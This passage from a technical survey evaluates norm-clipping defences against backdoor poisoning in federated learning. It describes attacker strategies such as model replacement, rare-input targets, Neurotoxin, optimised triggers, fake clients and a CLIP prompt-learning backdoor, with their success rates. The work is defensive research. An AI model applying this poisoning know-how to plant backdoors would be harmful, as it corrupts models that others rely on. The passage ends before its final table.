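The radius calculated in the experiments also doesn't account for changed labels. Xie and colleagues use a constant that holds for examples whose labels stay the same, but their attacker relabels the poisoned images as the digit 0. Their general theorem allows for label changes, but it would need a different constant. The calculated radius does not apply to a backdoor such as the green cars, where the attacker relabels real photographs without changing any pixels.

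The proof also assumes that the error is convex, so the experiments use a linear classifier instead of a neural network. It further assumes that all attacks happen in the same round and that the attackers behave honestly afterwards. If attacks recur at a fixed frequency, Xie and colleagues suggest applying the argument again for each one, but slow injection in every round leaves no honest rounds in between.

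Those honest rounds should make the certificate stronger, because each one multiplies the limit on the difference between the two models by 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This factor is below 1, so in theory the radius grows without limit as training continues. In the experiments the largest radius didn't grow, which Xie and colleagues attribute to numerical precision. A more basic reason is that ρ is more than 200 times σ at their default noise level, which makes the factor so close to 1 that no realistic number of rounds would matter. They advise using a smaller ratio if extra rounds are meant to enlarge the radius. With ρ only three times σ, a thousand rounds would nearly quadruple the radius. But the digit classifier has about 7,850 parameters, and the norm of the noise added to them would then be about 30 times the norm of the model.

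More noise gives a larger radius but a less accurate model, as Xie and colleagues' own results show. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) reports the same trade-off under an attack called F3BA. CRFL stopped the attack when there was enough noise for the radius to cover the trigger, but that much noise made the model far less accurate.

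## Backdoors that need large updates and backdoors on rare inputs

A norm limit caps how far malicious clients can move the global model in one round. Whether that stops a backdoor depends on how far the model has to move and whether honest training moves it back. Median scaling stops backdoors that need one very large update, but only delays those that an attacker can build up from many updates of ordinary size. The easiest of these to build affect inputs that honest clients almost never see.

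The distinction between backdoors that need large updates and backdoors on rare inputs came out of a disagreement between two papers. In 2019, "Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?" reported that bounding the norm of client updates and adding a little noise stopped the backdoors it tested. A year later, "Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning" described backdoors that survived both defences.

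### The dispute over norm bounds

Sun and colleagues ran the 2019 experiments on digits handwritten by 3,383 people. Each person was a client with about 100 images, and the server drew 30 clients per round. The attacker picked 30 of the writers and tried to make the global model classify those writers' 7s as 1s, regardless of how it classified other people's 7s.

The attacker knew the norm bound and trained its update to stay within it even after being multiplied by 30. With one malicious client in every round, a bound of 3 stopped the backdoor but a bound of 5 did not. Under the bound of 5, adding a little random noise to every parameter weakened the backdoor with little loss of accuracy.

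The backdoor became harder to plant as the attacker targeted more writers, from 10 to 50. Sun and colleagues say this is because the network has to fit more exceptions and because honest clients hold correctly labelled 7s by the same writers. They also warn that an attacker who expects to take part in several rounds might find a better strategy.

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues replied in *Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning* (2020). Their main change was to target edge cases, which are natural inputs from the tail of the data distribution whose probability of appearing in the training or test data is below some small value p. A model would normally classify these inputs correctly, but hardly any honest client holds one.

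| Task | Clients | Cohort | Rare inputs | Attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 | 10 | Southwest Airlines planes | truck |
| Handwritten digits | 3,383 | 30 | 7s from old Swedish church records | 1 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 10 | People in traditional Cretan costume | an unrelated class |
| Mood of tweets | 1,948 | 10 | Positive tweets about the director Yorgos Lanthimos | negative |
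| Next word in Reddit posts | 80,000 | 100 | Sentences about Athens | an unflattering word |

Wang and colleagues tested several attackers against five defences, including clipping updates to a fixed norm bound of 2 for images and 1.5 for tweets. One malicious client took part in every tenth round. The simplest attacker trained as instructed, but on a mixture of ordinary examples and mislabelled rare ones. Stronger attackers also kept their updates within a norm limit, and some scaled them up as in model replacement.

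The stronger attackers got their backdoors past all five defences on both the CIFAR-10 photographs and the tweets. Clipping slowed the simplest attacker but didn't stop it. Wang and colleagues suggest that this attacker plants some of the backdoor each time it participates.

A supporter of norm bounds could argue that a fixed bound of 2 was too loose, since the 2019 result depended on whether the bound was 3 or 5. Settling this required comparing common and rare targets under a bound tight enough to stop backdoors on the common ones.

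### Testing both kinds of target

Lycklama and colleagues ran that comparison, using targets from both sides of the dispute. They call a target prototypical if it resembles much of the honest clients' data, and a tail target if it doesn't. Here, "common" means prototypical and "rare" means tail.

| Setting | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 3,383 | 100 |
| Cohort | 30 | 40 |
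| Network | LeNet5 | ResNet-20 |
| Accuracy before the experiment | 88% | 80% |
| Common target | 310 images of 7s by 30 writers, labelled 1 | 30 photographs of green cars, labelled bird |
| Rare target | 660 images of 7s, mostly with a bar through the stem, labelled 1 | 784 pictures of Southwest Airlines planes, labelled truck |
| Multiplier for model replacement | 30 | 100 |

The multiplier on CIFAR-10 is 100 because the server applied only 40% of the average update, and 40/0.4 is 100.

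Green cars are "common" only in the sense that they resemble many other training images. CIFAR-10 has just 30 of them among its 50,000 training photographs, but it has thousands of other cars, and a model that starts labelling green cars as birds is likely to mislabel some of those too. Honest clients' training would then tend to correct the model.

The researchers compared an attacker who controlled one client in a single round with one who controlled a client in every round. They gave both attackers three strategies that adapt to the norm bound. The first trains within the bound, as in the 2019 experiments. The second changes only parameters that honest clients rarely change, and the third simulates future rounds to make the backdoor last.

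### Common targets need a long update

When the attacker controlled one client in one round and the server did not bound update norms, multiplying the update by 30 or 100 planted the backdoor immediately. A fixed norm bound of 4 on the digits and 5 on CIFAR-10 stopped all three strategies.

When the attacker had a client in every round and there was no norm bound, the attack success rate on common targets stayed above 95% on the digits and above 80% on CIFAR-10. Bounds of 1 and 5 prevented this with hardly any loss of main-task accuracy, but bounds of 10 and 30 did not prevent it. The attacker's choice of strategy mattered only when the bound was too loose. Under a suitable bound, all three strategies failed, with success rates within ten percentage points of one another.

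Setting the bound to 1.5 times the median norm also stopped the attacks on common targets, and the main task trained as fast as before. Lycklama and colleagues chose 1.5 because they expected a bound at the median itself to slow training drastically by discarding half the updates. Clipping shortens those updates instead of discarding them, so a bound at the median would probably slow training less than they expected.

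Their figures also suggest that a server facing only one malicious client per round could clip to two or three times the median, to spare honest clients with long updates, and probably lose little protection for common inputs. The bounds that this rule produced imply a median norm of about 0.16 to 0.57 on the digits and 1.3 to 1.9 on CIFAR-10. The fixed bound of 5 that worked on CIFAR-10 was therefore roughly three to four times the typical norm. The fixed bounds that failed were at least 16 times the typical norm, and a median bound with a multiplier of 15 also failed.

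The protection weakens as the number of malicious clients grows. The attackers in these tests divided the scaled update among themselves, so each needed a smaller multiplier. On the digits, two malicious clients out of 30 achieved almost nothing, but eight pushed the attack success rate above 50%. On CIFAR-10, two out of 40 achieved little, and the rate passed 50% when 20 were malicious.

These results fit the earlier arithmetic on aligned updates, which showed that in a cohort of 30, the sum of five identical updates is as long as the sum of 25 perpendicular ones. On the digits, the bound stopped working somewhere between two and eight malicious clients.

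With that many clients, attackers hardly need to manipulate their updates. Malicious clients that only trained on mislabelled data reached at least 60% of the success rate of those that also manipulated their updates. The norm bound had removed most of the advantage of manipulation, but it could not limit the number of malicious clients.

### Rare targets get through a tight bound

When the server clipped updates to 1.5 times the median norm, an attacker with one client in one round failed to insert backdoors on either rare or common inputs. Without a bound, the attack succeeded on both, but the backdoors on common inputs almost disappeared within a few rounds, while the one on rare digits lasted at least 200 rounds.

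When the attacker had a client in every round and the bound was 1.5 times the median, the attack success rate on rare targets reached 50% after about 75 rounds on the digits and 500 on CIFAR-10. On common targets it stayed below 10% throughout training. Because the bound was the same in both cases, a loose bound can't explain why Wang and colleagues succeeded.

The second backdoor took nearly seven times as many rounds as the first, but the attacker could move the model at most about twice as far in that time. On the digits, a malicious client that used the full bound could move the model by 1.5/30 = 0.05 median norms per round, or 3.75 in 75 rounds. On CIFAR-10, each client's update had a weight of only 1/100, so the limit was 0.015 per round, or 7.5 in 500 rounds. A server that applies a smaller fraction of the average update slows the attacker, but it slows honest training just as much.

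Backdoors on images of random noise were even easier to plant. Lycklama and colleagues had the attacker train on such images, which resemble nothing in any client's data, and the model memorised the attacker's labels almost perfectly in under 100 rounds.

For the noise images, training on mislabelled data worked about as well as manipulating the update. For the other rare targets, its success was within 50% of that achieved by manipulating the update. An attacker who only mislabels data can follow the training procedure exactly, so the size of its update won't necessarily reveal the attack.

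The comparison between common and rare targets is flawed because the attacker had more examples of the rare ones. It had 784 pictures of planes but only 30 of green cars, and about twice as many rare digits as common ones. The extra examples might have helped the attacker, regardless of rarity.

Another experiment answers much of this objection by adding a trigger to the same common images. No honest client's images contain the trigger, so the triggered images are rare inputs. If rarity is what matters, the attacks that failed without the trigger should succeed with it. Adding the trigger raised the attack success rate by more than 85 percentage points on the digits and by more than 25 on CIFAR-10. The smaller gain on CIFAR-10 means other factors may also matter, but the digits result is hard to explain without rarity.

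An attacker who can alter the input when the model is in use, for example by putting a sticker on an object, doesn't have to look for naturally rare inputs.

### Why honest training does not undo a rare backdoor

Lycklama and colleagues explain their results by memorisation. Natural data consist of a few large groups of similar examples and many tiny ones. They draw on Vitaly Feldman's theoretical work, which holds that a model has to memorise examples from the tiny groups to do well on them. If the training data contain one photograph of an unusual plane, the model must fit that photograph and its label to classify similar planes correctly. There are no similar examples to show whether the label is right, so the model fits an attacker's label in the same way.

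Honest training then does not specifically correct the memorised label, because each client trains the model to reduce errors on its own data. If the global model classifies Southwest planes as trucks and a client has no pictures of Southwest planes, this error does not affect the client's training loss. The client's updates may still disturb the backdoor by accident.

The earlier limit on accumulated displacement is 0.05/r, where r is the share of the backdoor that honest training removes per round. If honest training halves a common backdoor every three rounds, r is about 21% and the displacement never exceeds 0.24 median norms. If a rare backdoor takes 200 rounds to halve, r is about 0.35% and the displacement can reach 14 median norms. The attacker can therefore have about 60 times as much influence on the rare input under the same server bound.

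Rare inputs may also need a smaller change to begin with. Wang and colleagues derive a lower limit on the change by looking at a single layer of the network. Let x be the backdoor input as it arrives at that layer and x′ an ordinary input. The attacker wants a change Δ in the layer's weights that leaves the response to x′ as it was and shifts the response to x by some amount t, enough to produce the wrong label. So Δx′ = 0 and Δx = t, and subtracting gives Δ(x − x′) = t. The size of Δ must therefore be at least

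‖t‖ / ‖x − x′‖

If the backdoor input lies at distance 0.1 from an ordinary one, Δ has to be at least 10 times as large as the shift. At distance 5, a fifth of the shift may be enough. A 7 by one of 30 chosen writers lies close to thousands of other 7s, so a model that misclassifies it but classifies the others correctly has to change sharply between neighbouring inputs. The limit assumes that the layer's response to ordinary inputs stays exactly the same, which an attacker doesn't need. Backdoors close to ordinary inputs therefore tend to need larger updates, but the limit isn't an exact threshold.

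If these explanations are right, a few correctly labelled examples held by honest clients should weaken a backdoor on rare inputs. Wang and colleagues tested this by splitting the rare examples between the attacker and honest clients, who labelled them correctly. On all five tasks, the attack became less effective as the attacker's share fell from 100% to 50% and 10%. At 50% it was still fairly strong, so one or two honest clients with similar data don't guarantee protection.

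The network's capacity should also matter, since memorising exceptions takes spare parameters. In the same experiments, widening the image network made it easier to backdoor and narrowing it made it harder. The same was true of the text model, but shrinking it also made it worse at its main task.

However, honest training can help remove backdoors. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) tested several recent attacks with 10% of clients malicious, and continued training for 4,000 rounds after the attack ended. When honest clients used a higher learning rate, the model lost its backdoors much more easily. How long a backdoor survives therefore depends on ordinary training settings as well as on how rare its target is, and those settings are usually chosen to suit the main task.

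None of these experiments measures memorisation directly. The results would look much the same if the model had learned a general rule, such as one about planes in Southwest's colours, and the honest clients' data contained no counterexamples. The difference does not matter for the server, because honest training does not counteract the backdoor in either case.

### What a tighter bound would cost

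A server might try to suppress a backdoor on rare inputs by clipping well below the median, since the attacker's contribution is proportional to the norm bound. Clipping that low also shrinks honest updates.

Suppose the bound is already below the norm of every client's update, so the server shortens all the updates to the same length. Halving the bound then halves every client's contribution, including the attacker's, which is the same as halving the server's learning rate. A backdoor that took 75 rounds now takes about 150, but the honest clients' progress also takes twice as long. Halving the bound helps only if the server stops after a fixed number of rounds, and in that case the final model is also less accurate.

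A bound that clips only some honest updates can still reduce the attacker's relative influence, but it also reduces the influence of the honest clients with the longest updates, who often have unusual data. For example, a hospital might hold the only correctly labelled scans of a rare condition. Like the attacker, it is a single client teaching the model something that no other client's data support, so any limit strict enough to stop the attacker also stops the hospital.

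Lycklama and colleagues conclude that no norm bound can stop these attacks without sabotaging what the model learns from less typical data. They argue this rather than measure it. The measurements come from Wang and colleagues, who looked at other defences. They gave correctly labelled Southwest planes to ten honest clients and watched which updates the server accepted:

- Krum, which keeps a single update, never chose any of the ten.
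- Multi-Krum, which averages several such updates, chose them only when more than one appeared in the same round.
- Adding noise to the global model weakened the backdoor, but accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes fell further than accuracy on ordinary pictures.

In another test, one honest client held 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from WOW, a different airline. Krum blocked the backdoor, but the model also failed on WOW planes. Without a defence, the model learned both the WOW planes and the backdoor.

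Clipping to the median should be milder than any of these, since every client stays in the average and keeps the direction of its update. This is also why it does not stop a backdoor on rare inputs.

### How many clients can an attacker control?

Lycklama and colleagues still recommend norm bounds because they doubt that real attackers can take part round after round. An attacker with a few clients will probably be drawn once, which is enough to replace an undefended model. They estimate that being drawn consistently would require control of more than 1% of all clients, which means hundreds of thousands of devices in a large system.

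The attacker's average contribution depends on its share of all clients, whatever the cohort's size, so participation in every round is not quite the right measure, though. The table converts the 75-round attack on digits to other shares, assuming cohorts of 30 and a bound of 1.5 times the median. The last column gives the level at which the displacement stops growing if honest training halves the backdoor every 200 rounds.

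| Malicious share of clients | Malicious client appears once every | Rounds needed if nothing fades | Maximum displacement with fading (median norms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 1 round | 75 | 14 |
| 1% | 3 rounds | 250 | 4.3 |
| 0.1% | 33 rounds | 2,500 | 0.43 |
| 0.01% | 333 rounds | 25,000 | 0.04 |

In the experiment, the backdoor reached 50% success with a displacement of at most 3.75. By this rough estimate, an attacker with 1% of clients could just reach that success rate, while one with 0.1% never would. The 1% threshold therefore looks reasonable, but it depends on how quickly the backdoor fades. If the backdoor takes 2,000 rounds to halve instead of 200, about 0.1% of clients is enough.

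Wang and colleagues varied the attack frequency from every round to once in 100 rounds. Less frequent attacks worked more slowly, but they still gradually inserted the backdoor if training ran for long enough. The researchers mention no norm bound in that test, so it doesn't show what an attacker who attacks rarely can do against median scaling.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) estimates the share of clients that attackers could compromise in practice. It puts the limit at 0.1% for attackers who only poison data and 0.01% for those who manipulate updates, which requires breaking into the device. The figures come from surveys and discussions among specialists, not counts of real attacks.

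Their argument is mainly about cost. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker controlling 25% of clients, as some attack papers assume, would need 250 million phones. Phones cost about $25 each, and the attacker must then bypass their protections, avoid malware detection and keep the attack code compatible with a changing app. At that price, even 1% of a billion users would cost $250 million in hardware alone. Someone who controlled that many phones could make more money from bank fraud or stolen passwords. An insider at the app's developer might control that many, but would probably control the server as well, and then no aggregation rule would help.

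Attack and defence papers assume a far larger share of malicious clients. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) allows any share under half and calls this a standard assumption, and *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) tests up to eight malicious clients out of 20. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark, gives the attacker 10% of clients but has the server draw clients at random, which it considers more practical. In one set of tests, Lian and colleagues put four attacker-controlled clients into every cohort of ten. Tests with high shares can show where a defence breaks, but they are a poor basis for estimating the risk to a phone keyboard.

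Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested norm bounds with realistic shares of malicious clients, in systems of up to 34,000 clients. At the limits they considered practical, no attack reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point, and a fixed norm bound protected the model about as well as rules that need much more computation. But they studied only attacks that aim to ruin overall accuracy, which are easier to stop than backdoors. In the experiments of Lycklama and colleagues, such attacks began to work only when the bound was about 30 times the median, while backdoors on common inputs already had significant success at about 15 times. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple mislabelling can plant a backdoor despite strong defences, although it can't ruin accuracy even without a defence.

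They ran the strongest attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious. Accuracy was unaffected under two rules that discard suspicious values or updates, but under the norm bound it fell, though by less than five points. This is a warning about slow attacks, because small malicious contributions accumulated even though every honest client's training worked against them.

### Fake clients

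The cost argument assumes that the attacker has to take over real devices. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) considers an attacker who instead creates fake clients, using emulators to imitate many phones on one machine. *CARVY-FL* (2026) also describes attacks through either fake clients or compromised real ones. Large services such as Google's keyboard and Apple's Siri check for fake devices, but apps built on third-party federated learning software may not.

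Mozaffari and colleagues estimate the cost of controlling clients in a system that trains on traffic cameras or routers. They assume that control of a hacked device costs $1 and that one device in 100 runs the target application. Taking over 100 real clients then costs $10,000, because the attacker has to buy control of 10,000 devices. A hundred fake clients cost $100. An attacker can also combine the two by taking over a few real clients and using their data to generate realistic training data for many fake ones.

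The experiments used CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, 25 per round, and a fixed norm bound of 0.5. With 10% of clients malicious, 100 compromised real clients reduced accuracy to 41.7% for $10,000. Five real clients and 106 fake ones reduced it to 44.8% for $500, and entirely fake clients, with no real data, reduced it to 52.5% for $112. Raising the bound to 2 let attackers send larger updates. These attacks aim to ruin accuracy rather than plant backdoors, and the prices are assumptions, though the ratio between them matters more than their level. The results suggest that a server can't assume malicious clients are scarce if it can't tell real devices from emulators.

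A fake client would be well suited to planting a backdoor on rare inputs, because the attacker needs only some ordinary data, which are often public, and a few hundred mislabelled pictures. Wang and colleagues found their pictures of Southwest planes on Google Images.

### Small groups of institutions

The argument from scarcity fails when a few organisations, such as hospitals or banks, train a model together. Such groups have at most about 100 members, all of whom take part in every round. *Defending the Edge* (2025), which simulates ten institutions, points out that malicious members then make up a larger share of the participants in each round. One hostile member out of ten has a 10% weight in the average in every round.

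On the digits task, 75 rounds at a weight of 1/30 add up to 2.5 full client updates, which a client with a weight of 1/10 contributes in 25 rounds. The CIFAR-10 attack needed 500 rounds at a weight of 1/100, equivalent to 50 rounds in a group of ten. In a group of 100, the two attacks would need 250 and 500 rounds. These conversions are rough, since the tasks and models would differ, but training runs of this length are ordinary. The median norm still works as designed, because nine out of ten members are honest.

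Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that manipulated updates are unlikely in this setting because members are bound by contract, run professionally maintained systems and risk prosecution if they cheat. An outsider would have to break into a bank or hospital and stay there unnoticed. They also simulated members of the public feeding mislabelled data to 50 institutions, and found no effect on accuracy even under plain averaging, because honest institutions and users outweighed the few malicious ones.

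That result doesn't carry over to rare inputs, where there may be no honest data to outweigh the mislabelled examples. The attacker also doesn't have to break into anything, because training on mislabelled examples achieves much of what a manipulated update can. Someone who supplies records to one hospital, or labels its scans, could plant a backdoor this way. The hospital can inspect its own data, which a phone's owner never does, and in a small group that inspection is a better safeguard against backdoors on rare inputs than any limit the server sets on update norms.

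## Attacks designed to keep a normal norm

An attacker who knows that the server scales updates to the median norm can send updates with exactly that norm. Backdoors on rare inputs suit this approach, but attackers have other ways to make a normal-sized update effective. Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 tested norm limits against several of these methods. The limits stopped attacks that relied on one very large update, weakened some of the others, and barely affected the strongest.

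### Equal length, different direction

Median scaling multiplies each update by a factor that depends only on its norm, so it scales updates with the same norm by the same factor, whatever their direction. For example, the updates (3, 4) and (4, −3) are perpendicular, but both have norm 5. One might improve the model's recognition of birds while the other plants a backdoor.

If an attacker knows that the median norm in a round is 1.0, it can send a backdoored update of norm 1.0. The server leaves this update unchanged, and its norm is the most typical in the cohort. Keeping the median secret would make little difference, because the server scales any longer update down to 1.0.

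The attacker also wants the update to support the main task, so that accuracy doesn't fall, but this takes up very little of the available length. Suppose, as before, that a tenth of each honest update's length lies along a direction that the honest clients share, and the rest reflects each client's own data. A malicious update of norm 1 with the same tenth along the shared direction helps the main task as much as any honest update does. The squares of the lengths of perpendicular parts add up to the square of the norm, so the malicious update has √(1 − 0.01) = 0.995 left for the backdoor.

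### How small changes add up to a backdoor

The limit of fS/n per round still applies, but an attacker can spread the change over many rounds, as in the slow attacks on rare inputs. Lian and colleagues distinguish exposure (success while the attack continues) from persistence (success after it stops). Of the 19 attack studies they reviewed, 12 include no rounds of purely honest training after the attack, so those 12 studies' success rates don't show whether the backdoor would last.

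Several malicious clients can also split the change between them. Lian and colleagues tested this in 875 training runs. In their main experiments, the server drew ten of 100 clients at random each round, and the malicious clients did not multiply their updates. They compared one malicious client with four that used the same trigger, and in a few settings with 14. Adding malicious clients raised the attack success rate in every run, and the average increase ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the setting.

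Earlier work had credited much of this gain to splitting the trigger, so that each client trains on only one piece of it. When Lian and colleagues held the number of malicious clients fixed and tuned the split and unsplit versions equally, splitting changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. In another test with multiplied updates, one client that attacked four times came within 6.1 points of four clients that attacked once each. The number of malicious updates that reach the average therefore matters most, as the formula for the total displacement suggests.

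Some attacks, of which Neurotoxin is the best known, make the backdoor last longer by concentrating it in parameters that honest clients rarely change, so that honest training seldom overwrites it. The evidence is mixed. In *BackFed*'s experiments, the success of this approach depended on whether the malicious clients trained on the same data. With different data they chose different parameters, some of which honest clients probably also used. Lian and colleagues found that their own version of Neurotoxin did worse than an ordinary attack, though they caution that it may have been weaker than the original.

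The attacker can also adapt the trigger to the model by searching for a pattern that already pushes images towards the chosen label. The model then needs only a small change to respond fully to the trigger. Two attacks of this kind, A3FL and IBA, appear in most recent benchmarks. In the *BackFed* experiments on CIFAR-10, optimised triggers had a success rate of up to 60% before the attacker had sent any malicious updates. No limit on updates can prevent that part of the attack, because it exploits a weakness that honest training leaves in the model.

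### Norm clipping against different triggers

The *BackFed* benchmark includes 14 attacks and 17 defences. Its main experiments use two image tasks: CIFAR-10, with ten of 100 clients per round, and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten digits and letters, with 30 of 3,550 writers per round. The attacker controls 10% of the clients, so on average one update in ten is malicious. The attack starts after the model has converged and lasts 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds of honest training. Each defence first runs for a warm-up period without an attack, so that the model can adjust to the defence.

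The table shows attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack. The operator sets the norm limit in advance. The other two defences replace the average with the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median.

| Task and attack | Plain average | Norm clipping | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fixed pattern | 58.2 | 48.9 | 59.5 | 81.0 |
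| CIFAR-10, pattern split among clients | 37.8 | 9.5 | 16.2 | 61.6 |
| CIFAR-10, rare inputs | 46.6 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 54.0 |
| CIFAR-10, optimised trigger (A3FL) | 96.9 | 90.0 | 98.9 | 99.4 |
| CIFAR-10, optimised trigger (IBA) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| FEMNIST, fixed pattern | 65.2 | 66.9 | 26.4 | 99.4 |
| FEMNIST, pattern split among clients | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| FEMNIST, rare inputs | 91.6 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 96.5 |
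| FEMNIST, optimised trigger (A3FL) | 60.1 | 64.7 | 53.7 | 98.6 |
| FEMNIST, optimised trigger (IBA) | 97.6 | 98.0 | 99.8 | 99.5 |

On CIFAR-10, clipping reduced the success of the split pattern by 28 points, the fixed pattern by 9 and A3FL by 7. It did nothing against rare inputs or IBA. On FEMNIST it made no useful difference to any attack. The split pattern failed there even without a defence, so that result gives no information about clipping.

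Clipping also made the fixed-pattern backdoor fade sooner. After the attack on CIFAR-10 stopped, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% for 263 rounds under plain averaging and 127 under clipping. A3FL lasted the full 300 rounds under both.

The geometric median is a robust rule, but it did worse than plain averaging against most of the attacks. Part of the reason may be the size of the server's steps. *BackFed* found that a larger server learning rate makes a backdoor grow faster and then fade faster. Both medians behaved this way on CIFAR-10. The fixed-pattern backdoor peaked at 91% under the coordinate-wise median and faded within 6 rounds. Under the geometric median it peaked at 96% and faded within 70 rounds. Its peak under plain averaging was 71%.

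Clipping worked as intended against model replacement. On CIFAR-10, when all the malicious clients took part in a single round and scaled up their updates, the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time under plain averaging, 49.8% under the coordinate-wise median, 23.3% under the geometric median and 0.0% under clipping. Clipping also reduced accuracy the least of the three defences. Without an attack, the model reached 73.3% accuracy with clipping, compared with 74.8% with plain averaging, 68.9% with the geometric median and 54.1% with the coordinate-wise median.

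How much clipping helps also depends on the task. Lian and colleagues tested clipping combined with a small amount of random noise against four malicious clients out of 100. The attack success rate was 0.4% on handwritten digits, 66% on pictures of clothing and 71% on CIFAR-10. In preliminary runs without a defence, the same attack had succeeded at least 90% of the time on the first two tasks. Clipping and noise may both have contributed to the low rate on digits.

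*BackDFL*, a benchmark by Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (August 2026), extends the comparison to systems without a central server, in which each client averages its model with those of its neighbours in a network. It tests 13 defences on 20 clients, each connected to ten others. Three of the clients were malicious and attacked for 30 rounds. The table gives the attacks' success rates under norm clipping, in per cent, measured on the honest client whose model was most affected.

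| Task and clients' data | Neurotoxin | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, similar data | 24.5 | 23.5 | 78.5 |
| CIFAR-10, different data | 25.8 | 38.8 | 84.0 |
| Traffic signs, similar data | 35.7 | 58.2 | 80.6 |
| Traffic signs, different data | 29.1 | 52.7 | 74.6 |

Clipping held Neurotoxin's success rate below 36% in every case and was weakest against IBA. On CIFAR-10, IBA exceeded 67% against all 13 defences, so its success there was not particular to clipping. On traffic signs, however, when the clients' data were similar, six defences that reject suspicious models held IBA to 10% or less, while clipping left it at 81%. Those defences could identify the malicious models, so the strength of IBA's trigger does not fully explain its success against clipping.

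Bouchiha and colleagues also tested Neurotoxin with a central server, on the task of recognising physical activities from smartphone sensors. Three filters reduced the attack success rate to between 16% and 21%. Under three defences, including clipping, the backdoor remained until the end of training, with success rates of up to 84%. Bouchiha and colleagues attribute similar failures in the version without a server to the honest updates on this task pointing in similar directions over time. An attacker can follow those directions with small updates that clipping does not change.

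### One client that knows the bound

These benchmarks use attacks that were not designed for a particular norm limit. *Hammer and Anvil* instead assumes that the attacker knows the defence and its settings, and sees every honest update before sending its own. The researchers trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, which all took part in every round. They divided the images evenly and at random among the clients, and the trigger was either a stamped pattern or a faint image blended into the photograph. They counted an attack as successful if its success rate exceeded 50%.

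Against a norm bound, the attacker needed only the threshold out of everything it knew, and it scaled its update to exactly that length. With one malicious client in 20, the attack succeeded 90% of the time with the stamped pattern and 99% with the blended one. The model's accuracy was 88%, compared with 83% without a defence, so an operator watching accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

The researchers argue that a server would need a very small threshold to stop such an attack, which would greatly reduce accuracy. In their tests with eight malicious clients instead of one, the backdoor succeeded at every threshold they tried. Smaller thresholds delayed it but reduced accuracy by up to 20 points.

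This seems to contradict Lycklama and colleagues, who found that a tight bound stopped a malicious client that took part in every round. But the bound worked only against common targets, and a stamped pattern turns any image into a rare input. The attacker's update in *Hammer and Anvil* also counted for 1/20 of each step, compared with 1/100 in the CIFAR-10 tests of Lycklama and colleagues, so at the same bound it could move the model as far in 100 rounds as their attacker could in 500.

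The assumption that the attacker sees every honest update is unrealistic, but it matters much more for attacks on other defences. Against Krum, the attacker used the honest updates to place the malicious update just close enough to its neighbours for Krum to choose it.

### Fine-tuning after training

*Hammer and Anvil* proposes combining filters or robust aggregation rules with further training on clean data. Let δ be the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one. Filters and robust aggregation rules work best when δ is large, because the malicious updates then stand out. Further training works best when δ is small, because the backdoor is then only weakly embedded in the model. If filtering stops every attack with δ above some value δ₁, and further training removes every backdoor with δ below δ₂, an attacker can succeed only between δ₂ and δ₁. The two defences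 together therefore stop every attack if δ₂ is larger than δ₁.

In the second part, clipped super-fine-tuning, the server continues training the finished model on a small clean dataset of its own. It repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, and limits the length of each step because the process ruined the model without that limit. With 2,000 clean images, slightly fewer than one client held, this had the following effect on models trained under a norm bound and attacked with the stamped pattern (percentages, averaged over three runs).

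| Malicious clients out of 20 | Attack success before fine-tuning | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5 | 17.3 | 87.9 | 84.2 |
| 2 | 99.9 | 40.3 | 87.7 | 84.0 |
| 4 | 100.0 | 67.9 | 87.6 | 83.5 |
| 8 | 100.0 | 84.0 | 86.3 | 84.0 |

With the norm bound in place, fine-tuning raised the number of malicious clients needed for the attack from one to four. Fine-tuning alone left a single client's backdoor at 87%. The bound hadn't prevented the backdoor, but it had evidently kept it weak enough for fine-tuning to remove.

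The results also show that the theory is incomplete. Because δ compares averages, it is the same for one malicious client as for eight if they all send the same update. Yet the success rate after fine-tuning rose from 17% with one client to 84% with eight. How firmly the model learns a backdoor depends on how much malicious weight accumulates over the rounds as well as on the distance between updates in each round. The argument for two-part defences doesn't require δ to be the only factor, but a threshold measured with one malicious client won't work for eight.

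Combining fine-tuning with a filter worked better against the attacks. With Krum, FLAME or Multi-Metrics as the filter, the attacks failed even with eight malicious clients, at success rates of 14% to 36%. Without fine-tuning, Krum had failed against one malicious client, FLAME against two and Multi-Metrics against four. Accuracy was between 75% and 80% with a filter and fine-tuning, compared with about 84% with the norm bound and fine-tuning.

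This defence also requires the server to have enough clean data. With 500 images instead of 2,000, fine-tuning reduced the accuracy of the norm-bounded model with one malicious client from 88% to 73%. The threat model in *BackFed* excludes such data because federated learning exists for cases where the data cannot be gathered in one place, though a small group of hospitals may realistically be able to share a test set.

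### A median bound in prompt learning

Most of these experiments train a whole image classifier, but some newer systems start from a large pretrained model and share only a small addition to it. In prompt learning with CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions, each client keeps CLIP fixed and trains a few vectors that precede the class name in the caption. The server averages only those vectors. The update is tiny, so one might expect it to leave less room for a backdoor.

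Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2025) show in *SABRE-FL* that a median bound can leave enough room for a backdoor. A quarter of the clients in their experiments were malicious. These clients added faint noise to some of their images, relabelled them, and optimised the noise together with the prompt vectors. In one baseline, the server clipped updates to a threshold taken from the median of the clients' updates. This is one of the few direct tests of a median bound against backdoors. The table gives the percentage of triggered images that the model assigned to the attacker's class.

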